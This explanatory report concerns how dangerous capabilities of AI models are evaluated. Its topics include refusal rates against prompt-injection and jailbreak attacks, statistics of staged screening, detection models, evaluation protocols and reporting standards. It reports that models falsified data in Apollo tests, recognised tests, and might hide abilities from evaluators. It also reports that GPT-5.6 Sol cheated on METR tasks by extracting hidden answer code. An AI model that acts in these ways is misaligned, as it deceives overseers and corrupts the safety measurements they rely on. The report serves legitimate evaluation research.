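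In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days with it. OpenAI checked whether recognising tests affected the results of its coding tasks by removing every case in which either model had mentioned a test. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that recognition explains the whole improvement, though it could still explain some of it if GPT-6 Astra recognised tests without mentioning them.

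### How strong are the safeguards?

Because attackers can retry, an average refusal rate can be misleading. On one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

For this reason, some tests count repeated attempts. Using 1,810 attacks of this kind, the testing company Gray Swan estimated that the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with attackers who adapt to the model's answers over a long conversation, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

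Estimating how much effort it takes to bypass a safeguard is more useful than testing the claim that nobody can, because a single bypass refutes that claim and no number of failed attacks can prove it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, acknowledges that testers could bypass every system in some way. But the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal" (generally effective) jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

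Such estimates can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which worked against the best-defended systems. A safeguard's strength also depends on how the developer releases the model. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models was effective, but that someone who downloaded the model might undo this with further training.

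### From a capability to a risk

AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy would help a human attacker. Measuring that would take a trial like the ones with novices. An expert who could have broken into the network anyway might save time by using a model but would not succeed more often.

If such a trial finds no significant difference, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out any effect too large to count as harmless.

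Even a precise result applies only to the safe task that participants performed. The paper suggests first checking how well performance on that task predicts performance on similar tasks. Its example of a strong enough prediction is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that performance on the safe task explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the others. That is a modest standard for a decision about weapons, since almost three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

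Risk also depends on what other resources attackers have. CSIS compares these resources to the rungs of a ladder, where the harm is out of reach until enough rungs are in place. If a model explained perfectly how to enrich uranium, a novice still couldn't build a bomb without uranium and centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry might save years of work. The same ability can help defenders. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

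The Zero Energy result is hard to turn into a risk estimate for similar reasons. A real attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards, find a way into the network and avoid its security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. The centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test could understate the danger for some organisations.

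A calculation shows how these inferences fit together. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt some attack, and 2% would succeed without the model and 5% with it. If all of these people could use the model freely, it would add about 30 successful attacks. If safeguards prevented 90% of these people from getting useful help, the model would add about 3.

Suppose instead that the developer has not measured any of this. It sends the model 500 harmful requests with the safeguards on, and the model refuses them all. The developer concludes that the model lacks the capability and publishes its weights. But the refusals only showed how the model responds to those requests with its safeguards on. Anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing, so the expected number of additional attacks would be close to 30. If the developer had tested the model with its safeguards off, it could have discovered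 the capability while it still controlled access.

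## How often would a staged pipeline miss a dangerous model?

Doctors face a similar question when they give everyone a quick test and then give a slower test only to those who test positive. They describe each test by its sensitivity and specificity. For AI models, sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears.

Here is an example with invented figures. A developer has 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The first screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The specialist assessment has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the two stages make their errors independently. On average, the results would be:

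| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Models that go to specialists | 4.75 | 28.5 | 33.25 |
| Models that the specialists flag | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Models that either stage clears | 0.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 |

The pipeline finds 85.5% of the dangerous models. On average, it misses 0.7 of the five, and it has a 54% chance of missing at least one.

Without the screen, specialists would assess all 100 models, miss 0.5 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 4.8 harmless ones. The screen therefore saves 67 specialist assessments and avoids about 3.3 false alarms, but lets through an extra 0.2 dangerous models.

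The developer treats a model as dangerous only if it tests positive at both stages, so the pipeline can't be more sensitive than its least sensitive stage. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a first test with poor sensitivity gives the whole sequence poor sensitivity, even if the second test is excellent. If the screen caught only 60% of dangerous models, even perfect specialists would find only three in every five.

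In this example, though, the specialists cause about two thirds of the misses. Raising their sensitivity from 90% to 95% would prevent slightly more misses than raising the screen's to 100%.

### Requiring both tests, or either one

A developer could instead treat a model as dangerous if either test flags it. It would accept the screen's flags without checking them and send the other 67 models to specialists. The pipeline would miss a dangerous model only if both tests missed it, which happens 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, so the sensitivity would be 99.5%. But a harmless model would have to pass both tests to be cleared, so the specificity would fall to about 67%. The developer would put unnecessary safeguards on about 32 harmless models, and its specialists would have twice as much work as before.

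Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated the same choice for COVID-19. They assumed that 20,000 people in a population of 100,000 were infected, and that a rapid test had a sensitivity of 70% and a laboratory test 90%:

| Strategy | Infected people found | Healthy people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test for everybody | 18,000 | 1,600 |
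| Laboratory test only after a positive rapid test | 12,600 | 48 |
| Laboratory test only after a negative rapid test | 19,400 | 3,952 |

Confirming the positives required only 16,400 laboratory tests, but this approach missed 7,400 infected people. That might be acceptable if a false alarm did more harm than a missed case. With dangerous AI models a miss is worse, but even a screen that flags models readily does not help if the specialists then wrongly clear the model.

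Pokharel and colleagues also note that the order of the tests does not affect the combined accuracy. The cheap test goes first only to save money and time.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the two stages' errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) explains that researchers often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers rarely report how their tests' errors are related. The assumption is doubtful for AI models because weak elicitation could make both stages miss the same model.

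The formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of disease in sheep, allow for this. If the two tests have sensitivities s₁ and s₂, then

sensitivity when both must be positive = s₁s₂ + c

sensitivity when either is enough = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − c,

where c is the covariance. It measures how much more often the two tests agree about a dangerous model than they would by chance. In the invented example, c can be at most 0.045, when every dangerous model that the screen misses is one that the specialists would have missed too. A similar adjustment applies to specificity:

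| Rule | Measure | Independent errors | Errors that coincide fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must be positive | Sensitivity | 85.5% | 90% |
| Both must be positive | Specificity | 98.5% | 95% |
| Either is enough | Sensitivity | 99.5% | 95% |
| Either is enough | Specificity | 66.5% | 70% |

The staged pipeline catches more dangerous models when the screen and the specialists tend to miss the same ones, because a model the screen wrongly clears is then more likely to be one the specialists would have missed anyway. Shared errors do the most harm when either test is enough to flag a model, because that rule relies on one test catching what the other misses.

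However, the table keeps the sensitivity of each stage fixed, and weak elicitation would lower the sensitivity of both stages. Suppose one dangerous model in ten hides its ability at both stages, and the original figures hold for the other nine. The staged pipeline would then find 77% of dangerous models, and the rule that either test is enough would find just under 90%. A developer that measured each stage separately and assumed independence would expect the either-test rule to find 97%, so under that rule it would miss almost four times as many dangerous models as it expected.

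More tests of the same kind would not solve this, just as repeated refusals add little evidence beyond the first. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that recognises a test and follows a single strategy in response, which limits how much can be learned from all its results together. In the example where one dangerous model in ten stays hidden, even unlimited clean results could lower the odds that a model is dangerous by at most a factor of ten.

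Making the stages fail for different reasons would help more. If the screen uses ordinary prompts, the specialists could fine-tune the model or use a low-refusal version, provided the developer gives them that access. They should also not reuse the screen's questions, because leaked answers could make both stages flag the same harmless model.

### Why the real figures are unknown

No one appears to have published a measurement of a real staged pipeline's sensitivity to dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says only that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, found it hard to infer a detection rate from reports by either METR or Apollo Research. The reports gave the share of tasks a model completed or the share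 of responses that showed some behaviour, neither of which is the chance of missing a dangerous model.

The miss rate is hard to measure partly because evaluators have no agreed list of dangerous models to test the pipeline on. Doctors can often check a quick test against a better one, but for AI models the best test available is usually the specialist assessment, which is also sometimes wrong.

Staging makes the problem worse, because specialists normally assess only the models that the screen has flagged. If evaluators calculated the screen's sensitivity from those models alone, they would always get 100%. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates from this kind of testing are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for it. Developers could send specialists a random sample of cleared models, but it would need to be large. In the invented example, only about 1 in 270 cleared models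 is dangerous, so a sample of 20 would have about a 7% chance of including one.

There are also too few dangerous models to measure sensitivity precisely. If a pipeline flagged all five dangerous models in a test, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55% (the lower 95% confidence bound). To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, evaluators would need roughly 190 dangerous models.

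### How much can change between tests

Even a correct result goes out of date. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, which would fit AISI's finding that it has been doubling every few months for cyber tasks. Over the six months that Microsoft allows between screens, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If a company's best model could do six-hour tasks at one test, its successor could do 17-hour tasks at the next. On Microsoft's scale for autonomy, the company's best model would have moved from the medium level towards the high one.

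This growth rate describes successive leading models. A single model will usually improve more slowly after its release, so the factor of 2.8 is more relevant to a product that the developer keeps updating under the same name. Danger also does not necessarily grow in proportion to task length.

The alert level, at which developers act before a model reaches the capability threshold, has to allow for growth between tests. If they test every T months and need another L months to assess the model and install safeguards, then

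alert level = threshold ÷ 2^((T + L)/4).

If the measured ability doubled every four months, a threshold at 40-hour tasks would need an alert level of 10 hours, given tests every six months and two months of further work. With monthly tests, the alert level could be about 24 hours. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. Raman and colleagues suggest setting thresholds well below human expert level, for example halfway, especially for models whose weights the developer will publish. At the same doubling rate, a threshold set halfway would give only four months' warning.

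Policies vary in how firmly they commit developers to a schedule. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found requirements on how often to evaluate in nine of twelve developers' policies. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says only that the developer "may" test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

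A wider margin also gives specialists more work. If a lower cut-off raised the screen's sensitivity from 95% to 99% but reduced its specificity from 70% to 50%, specialists would have to assess 19 more models. They would find about 0.18 additional dangerous models, or one for every 107 extra assessments.

Testing on a fixed schedule works badly when a model improves suddenly, for example because of a new tool. If the tool arrives at a random time and tests are six months apart, the next test is an average of three months away. Microsoft therefore repeats its deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk changes materially, for example if users become able to fine-tune it. But a developer may not know about a tool that someone else has built, so it still needs to test regularly.

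### A formal model of detection

Bova and colleagues model how quickly evaluators would notice that AI systems had crossed a danger threshold. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests exist for each level. In their model, tests never give false alarms, but they can miss an ability. Evaluators estimate the danger as the highest level that any test has detected, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

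If the tests are equally good at every level, the chance that evaluators have still not noticed the crossing is

P(miss) = exp(−kd),

where d is how far the systems have gone past the threshold and k is the tests' detection rate. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and compare strong tests with tests that have a quarter of the detection rate. Their results fit rates of about 2 and 0.5. If danger rises by one point per period, the strong tests detect the crossing after an average of half a period. The weak tests take about 1.5 periods when they detect it at all, and they miss it altogether just under 10% of the time.

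The results are much worse if evaluators stop building good tests soon after the threshold. With a detection rate of 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 10% for the strong tests and 40% for the weak ones. If the threshold lies beyond the range of the good tests, the chance exceeds 80% in both cases. Evaluators therefore need tests that are harder than the threshold requires, which give them more chances to catch a model that the earlier tests missed.

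If evaluators put all their effort into tests above the threshold, they would not see the danger rising and might have no safeguards ready when they detected it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests of more severe danger. They worry that commercial competition will lead developers to cut spending on new tests. Early tests would stay accurate for a while, so people might believe they understood the danger just as the tests stopped working.

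These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real evaluations. The formula also assumes that each new test is an independent chance of detection, which would not hold for a model that could hide its ability in every test.

*CENTRY* (2026), a later model of continual risk monitoring, turns a limit on the average delay into a deadline for detection. If the average delay is at most D, evaluators can be at least 1 − δ confident of detecting the problem within D/δ. For example, if the average delay is at most one month, they can be at least 95% confident of detecting it within 20 months. This bound is very cautious and holds only if the model's other assumptions are correct.

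### When every leading model trips the screen

A screen that looks for frontier capabilities will tend to flag every leading model, whether or not it is dangerous. It then affects only which of the other models go to specialists. In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 100 models are leading models and that 4 of these are dangerous:

| | Leading models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 10 | 90 |
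| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 |
| Models that the screen flags | 10 | 23.25 |
| Sensitivity of the screen | 100% | 75% |
| Specificity of the screen | 0% | 75% |

These figures add up to the same totals as before, so the screen's overall sensitivity is still 95%, but its sensitivity for the models it sorts is only 75%. A developer that quoted the overall figure would be taking credit for flagging models that everyone already knew needed a closer look.

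Flagging a leading model provides no evidence about whether it is dangerous. Kaur makes the same point about red teaming: an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish them. The benchmark scores may still be useful, for instance if they show that a model has improved much more in biology than in programming.

Developers have good reason to send leading models straight to specialists. Waiting for the screen's results could take days out of a testing period that may last only a few weeks. Developers might also be tempted to raise the cut-off so that the screen no longer flagged every leading model. If they did this only to reduce the number of flags, some dangerous models would no longer reach a specialist. They can avoid both problems by running the benchmarks alongside the specialist assessment and completing the assessment whatever the benchmark scores.

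The screen still saves 67 specialist assessments on the other models. It can also run during training, as Microsoft's does. The Frontier Model Forum notes that if scores jump during training and further tests confirm the jump, a developer may tighten security for the rest of the run. The scores of successive models also show how fast the danger may be growing, which the developer needs to know to set its safety margin.

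But the screen becomes riskier as ordinary models improve. If 20 of the other 90 models were dangerous instead of one, a screen with a sensitivity of 75% would miss five of the dangerous ones. The developer would have to lower the cut-off or replace general benchmarks with tests closer to the harm.

The developer could also abandon the screen and send every model to specialists. In the original example, they would assess the 67 cleared models to find about 0.22 additional dangerous ones, or roughly 300 assessments for each one found. At two weeks per assessment, that is more than 11 years of work for one team. Preventing a catastrophe could easily justify that work, but the developer would also need enough qualified specialists. If tripling their workload made them hurry, and their sensitivity fell from 90% to below 85.5%, they would find fewer dangerous models than the staged pipeline.

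## How is a multi-part evaluation protocol standardised?

In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio later gave the test to both models, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains that OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer to each question, whereas SecureBio's method requires a model to find every correct answer. The easier format may have hidden an improvement from o1 to o3.

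*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation protocol as all the operational procedures of an evaluation, from the choice of questions to the prompts and the scoring. (The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.) If two evaluators follow the same protocol, other people can compare their results. Because the protocol is set before testing starts, it is also harder for an evaluator to pick a convenient rule after seeing the scores.

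### What a protocol has to fix

| Part | What to settle in advance | What can go wrong if it is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who would cause the harm, and where the model would help | A developer tests help for experts and claims to have ruled out help for beginners |
| Tasks | Which questions or exercises, how many, and in what format | An easy format hides the difference between two models |
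| Model version | Which version, with which safeguards | The score describes a model that nobody will use |
| Elicitation budget | Prompts, tools, attempts, time and computation | A low score may only mean that the evaluators made little effort |
| Human baseline | Who the people are, how long they have and what they may use | "Better than experts" may mean better than experts in a hurry |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, including what to do about cheating | The same answers can produce very different scores |
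| Decision rule | Which result leads to which action | A developer can explain away any score |
| Report | What to publish, and what to show only to a trusted third party | Outsiders cannot check the other seven parts |

Developers have differed on which version of a model to test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a comparison of reports on older models, found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both before and after adding safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards, so it could not show what someone who got past them would find. Testing an unfinished version can also make a score too low. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

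Elicitation is harder to standardise, because a prompt can suit one model and not another. The International Network recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A protocol could then fix the effort, for example at 20 hours of work on prompts for each model, and leave the wording open. Evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

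Evaluators also need to avoid overfitting, which here means choosing the prompt that happens to do best on one set of questions. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the highest score, some of that score is luck. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another would remove most of this effect.

Developers often leave out the decision rule. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why a model's results indicate safety, even though those results often look strong.

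### Linking each task to a claim

A developer could standardise all eight parts and still choose a task that has little to do with the danger. In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) offer a way to check for this, called evidence-centred benchmark design. They adapted it from educational testing, where examiners have to show that a reading comprehension exam really measures reading comprehension.

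The designers first state what the benchmark is for, who will use it and how they should interpret the results. Suppose they want to know whether a model could help a science undergraduate work out why a virology experiment failed. They would then make five sets of choices, which Liu and colleagues call modules:

- **Capability:** what the benchmark measures. Here it is the ability to diagnose a failed experiment from a beginner's incomplete description.
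- **Content:** the pool of possible test items. These could be descriptions and photographs of harmless experiments that went wrong.
- **Adaptation:** how each model receives the items, including the prompt and any tools. The conditions should not put some models at a disadvantage.
- **Assembly:** which items from the pool the evaluators use. If they can afford only 60 out of 300, the 60 still have to cover the main laboratory techniques.
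- **Evidence:** how evaluators turn each answer into a score, and the scores into a measurement of the capability.

For each module, the designers must describe their choice, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. The last step takes the most work. A designer might justify the items by arguing that beginners often fail at troubleshooting. To support this, she could ask virologists whether each item requires diagnosing a problem or only recalling a fact, or check whether people who use higher-scoring models do better in a laboratory.

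Liu and colleagues turned the method into a worksheet of 20 questions and applied it to three language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. They found that the benchmarks' creators had often not justified or validated their choices, and that some had defined the capabilities poorly. The method requires designers to write down which theory of capability they are using, though it does not settle which theory is right.

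### Meta's tests of Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) shows how a developer can organise many tests around a few claims. Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small programming model whose weights Meta published. Meta tested its capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons, and compared it with three other open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick.

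Meta divided the biology tests into two domains, knowledge and experimental design. Knowledge includes textbook facts and the practical know-how that people normally pick up in a laboratory. Experimental design includes planning experiments and finding mistakes in them. Within each domain, Meta distinguished public tests, private tests of "dual-use" skills, and private tests of high-risk skills, which correspond closely to the steps of making a harmful agent. In its own high-risk tests, Meta replaced the dangerous organisms with safer ones that have similar properties.

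These are some of the results, with the type of test as Meta's overview lists it:

| Domain and type | Test | CWM | Other three models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, public | WMDP, biology questions | 78.1% | 83.2–86.4% | – |
| Knowledge, private dual-use | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 38.5–47.4% | 33.0% |
| Knowledge, private dual-use | Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 23.8% | 25.7–40.7% | 22.0% |
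| Knowledge, private high-risk | Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 33.2–48.1% | 31.0% |
| Experimental design, public | BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 12.5–25.0% | – |
| Experimental design, private dual-use | None | – | – | – |
| Experimental design, private high-risk | Meta BioProtocol Proxy | 43.6% | 46.0–51.0% | – |

A grid like this makes gaps easy to see. Meta had no private dual-use test of experimental design. It could arguably have used the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory work. Meta's overview lists that test under knowledge, but the report describes it in the section on experimental design. Under evidence-centred design, Meta would have to decide which claim the test supports.

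In its cybersecurity tests, Meta gave each model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule suits a threat model in which attackers can retry. CWM solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, while the other three models solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took over any of the ten machines in a more realistic test. Meta gave the models only basic tools and did not test them on a realistic company network.

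Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available, and placed it at the "moderate" level in its safety framework. The scores support Meta's conclusion if the right comparison is with the best open model on each test, because CWM did not score highest on any test in the report's tables. However, it beat Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick on BioLP-Bench, so Meta's summary that CWM consistently performed at or below the level of the other models is slightly too strong.

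Reed and colleagues suggest that a score below human experts can be a natural threshold for ruling out a dangerous capability. This rule would not have cleared CWM, which roughly matched the experts on all three tests for which the table gives an expert score. Meta cleared CWM under a rule about added risk, which could be zero even if all four models were dangerous. The three comparison models date from 2025, so the report does not compare CWM with the best open models of May 2026.

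Meta did not test what would happen if somebody fine-tuned CWM for harmful purposes. In its threat model, Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption matters a lot because anyone can download and modify CWM. Meta acknowledges the gap and plans to include such fine-tuning in future tests.

### A decision rule for uplift studies

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, goes further by fixing the decision rule for a study with human participants. The framework has three groups of criteria:

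- **Participants:** they must have some relevant education, but not too much. In the biology study, this meant at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but no completed major or minor in the life sciences.
- **Threat scope:** the study specifies which weapons and which steps of an attack it covers. Most scenarios involved an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, while the nuclear one involved smuggling material.
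- **Model capability:** four criteria decide whether the model provides uplift, and it must meet all of them.

The most important of the four is material uplift, for which the study compared three groups. One group planned an attack on paper, using only the internet. Another did the same, then revised its plans on a second day with the model's help. The third used the model from the start. Comparing plans made with and without the model shows "generative" uplift, the model's help in making a plan. Comparing the second group's plans before and after revision shows "revisionist" uplift, the model's help in improving an existing plan.

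Experts scored each step for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which plans had involved the model. Under the framework, uplift is material if, on at least one measure, both comparisons show an increase that is statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. Because there are many measures, the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Without it, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive.

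The other three criteria concern the quality of the help. Experts must rate at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert-level instruction. More than 70% of the plans made with the model must have involved practical scientific or technical instructions. The experts' average estimates of the chance of success must exceed thresholds based on how often real attempts have succeeded.

The study tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, according to the paper, although the groups in its results table add up to 531. The table below shows the findings:

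| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Practical instruction | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% (below threshold) | 11% (above threshold) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96.0% | 7% (below threshold) | 2.6% (below threshold) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96.0% | 23% (above threshold) | 21% (above threshold) |
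| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97.0% | 8% (below threshold) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion. All four domains met both criteria on instruction, so the developer would have flagged all four if it had judged the model by its instructions alone.

Requiring both kinds of uplift is a sensible precaution. In the revisionist comparison, people may improve a plan on the second day simply because they have had more time, and no group spent a second day revising without the model. The generative comparison does not have this problem, so requiring both reduces the risk of crediting the model with the effect of extra work. It also makes the rule stricter, because a model that was useful only for improving existing plans would not meet it.

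The 10% rule has a drawback too. If a model raised the estimated chance of success from 2% to 11%, the increase of 9 percentage points would fall just below the threshold, even though the chance had become more than five times as high. Under the uplift ratio from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, the same result would exceed a danger threshold of 5. Both rules are precise and can be set in advance, so evaluators who agree to set a rule in advance must still choose which one to use.

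Nobody carried out the plans, and the chances of success are experts' estimates. Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model on examples of the problem and updating its content filters. When Amazon retested the model under the same framework, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is evidence that the safeguards worked in the study, but not that the model had lost the underlying capability.

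### How much the scoring rule can matter

METR (2026) published an unusually clear example in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

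| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress.

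Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with completing a long task when it only found a shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts removes data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a figure of 11.3 hours, but METR did not consider this or either of the other two figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. A protocol should therefore also state when evaluators must reject a measurement, for example when a model cheats on more than a set share of tasks. METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of the instructions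 can affect how often a model cheats, so the protocol has to standardise those as well.

### Reporting the results

Readers can judge these choices only if the developer reports them. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting them. The team came from organisations including GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford University. They built on an earlier checklist for reports of CBRN tests and consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

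The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. It does not fully cover red teaming or uplift trials, which need further requirements. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the threat model, an example question, and which scores would show that a capability is present or absent
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, and how well graders agreed
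- **Elicitation:** the model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits on computation
- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how human participants did and who they were, or another comparison if there were none
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about it

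A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only a stated minimum. For example, listing the elicitation methods earns half a point, but the full point also requires details such as the time limits and sampling settings. The information must be in the report itself, so a link to the benchmark's original paper does not count.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a decision rule. A score below 60% would be strong evidence against the capability, because the questions are much easier than the real task. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence for it and would lead to further tests. This is how a first screen should work. Writing down the threshold in advance prevents the developer from raising it after a model scores 65%.

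When some details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can black out part of an example question, or give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Without these options, the developers that tested the most realistic threats would get the lowest marks for transparency.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen of the criteria were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. But no single test came close to meeting all 16. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another.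 The best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would prove their conclusions wrong. The Gemini report also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model was ahead of experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The original chart showed steady progress but not that the model had reached expert level.

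These three reports came out before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed. All three markers had also helped write the standard. To reduce the risk of bias, they asked the companies to comment and usually had two people assess each test separately. More recent reports may do better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of tests, but a developer can run many tests and still report them poorly.

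STREAM measures the quality of a report, not of the tests it describes. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test, though the account would give readers enough information to see that the test was bad.

### What official standards cover

The EU's Code of Practice does set requirements for the tests themselves. They must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility:

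- **Internal validity** means that the results are accurate for the test setting and free from flaws in method. METR's difficulty with cheating is a problem of internal validity.
- **External validity** means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Meta's lack of a realistic company network limits the external validity of its cybersecurity results.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and test conditions.

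A test can have one of these qualities without the others. Anyone who repeated OpenAI's single-answer virology test might get 59% for o3 every time, but that score would still be a poor basis for comparing o3 with o1.

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released draft voluntary guidelines titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). It asked for comments by the end of March. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide, published in July, builds on it and still links to the January draft.

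Both documents mainly cover automated tests. The network explicitly leaves out red teaming, expert assessment, agent tasks, propensity tests and uplift studies, as well as how to design new tests and interpret results. It refers evaluators to other organisations for some of these, such as METR for agents and RAND for uplift studies. Official guidance is therefore most developed for the automated tests used in a first screen. For most of a specialist assessment, evaluators must rely on methods from researchers and developers, such as Amazon's framework.

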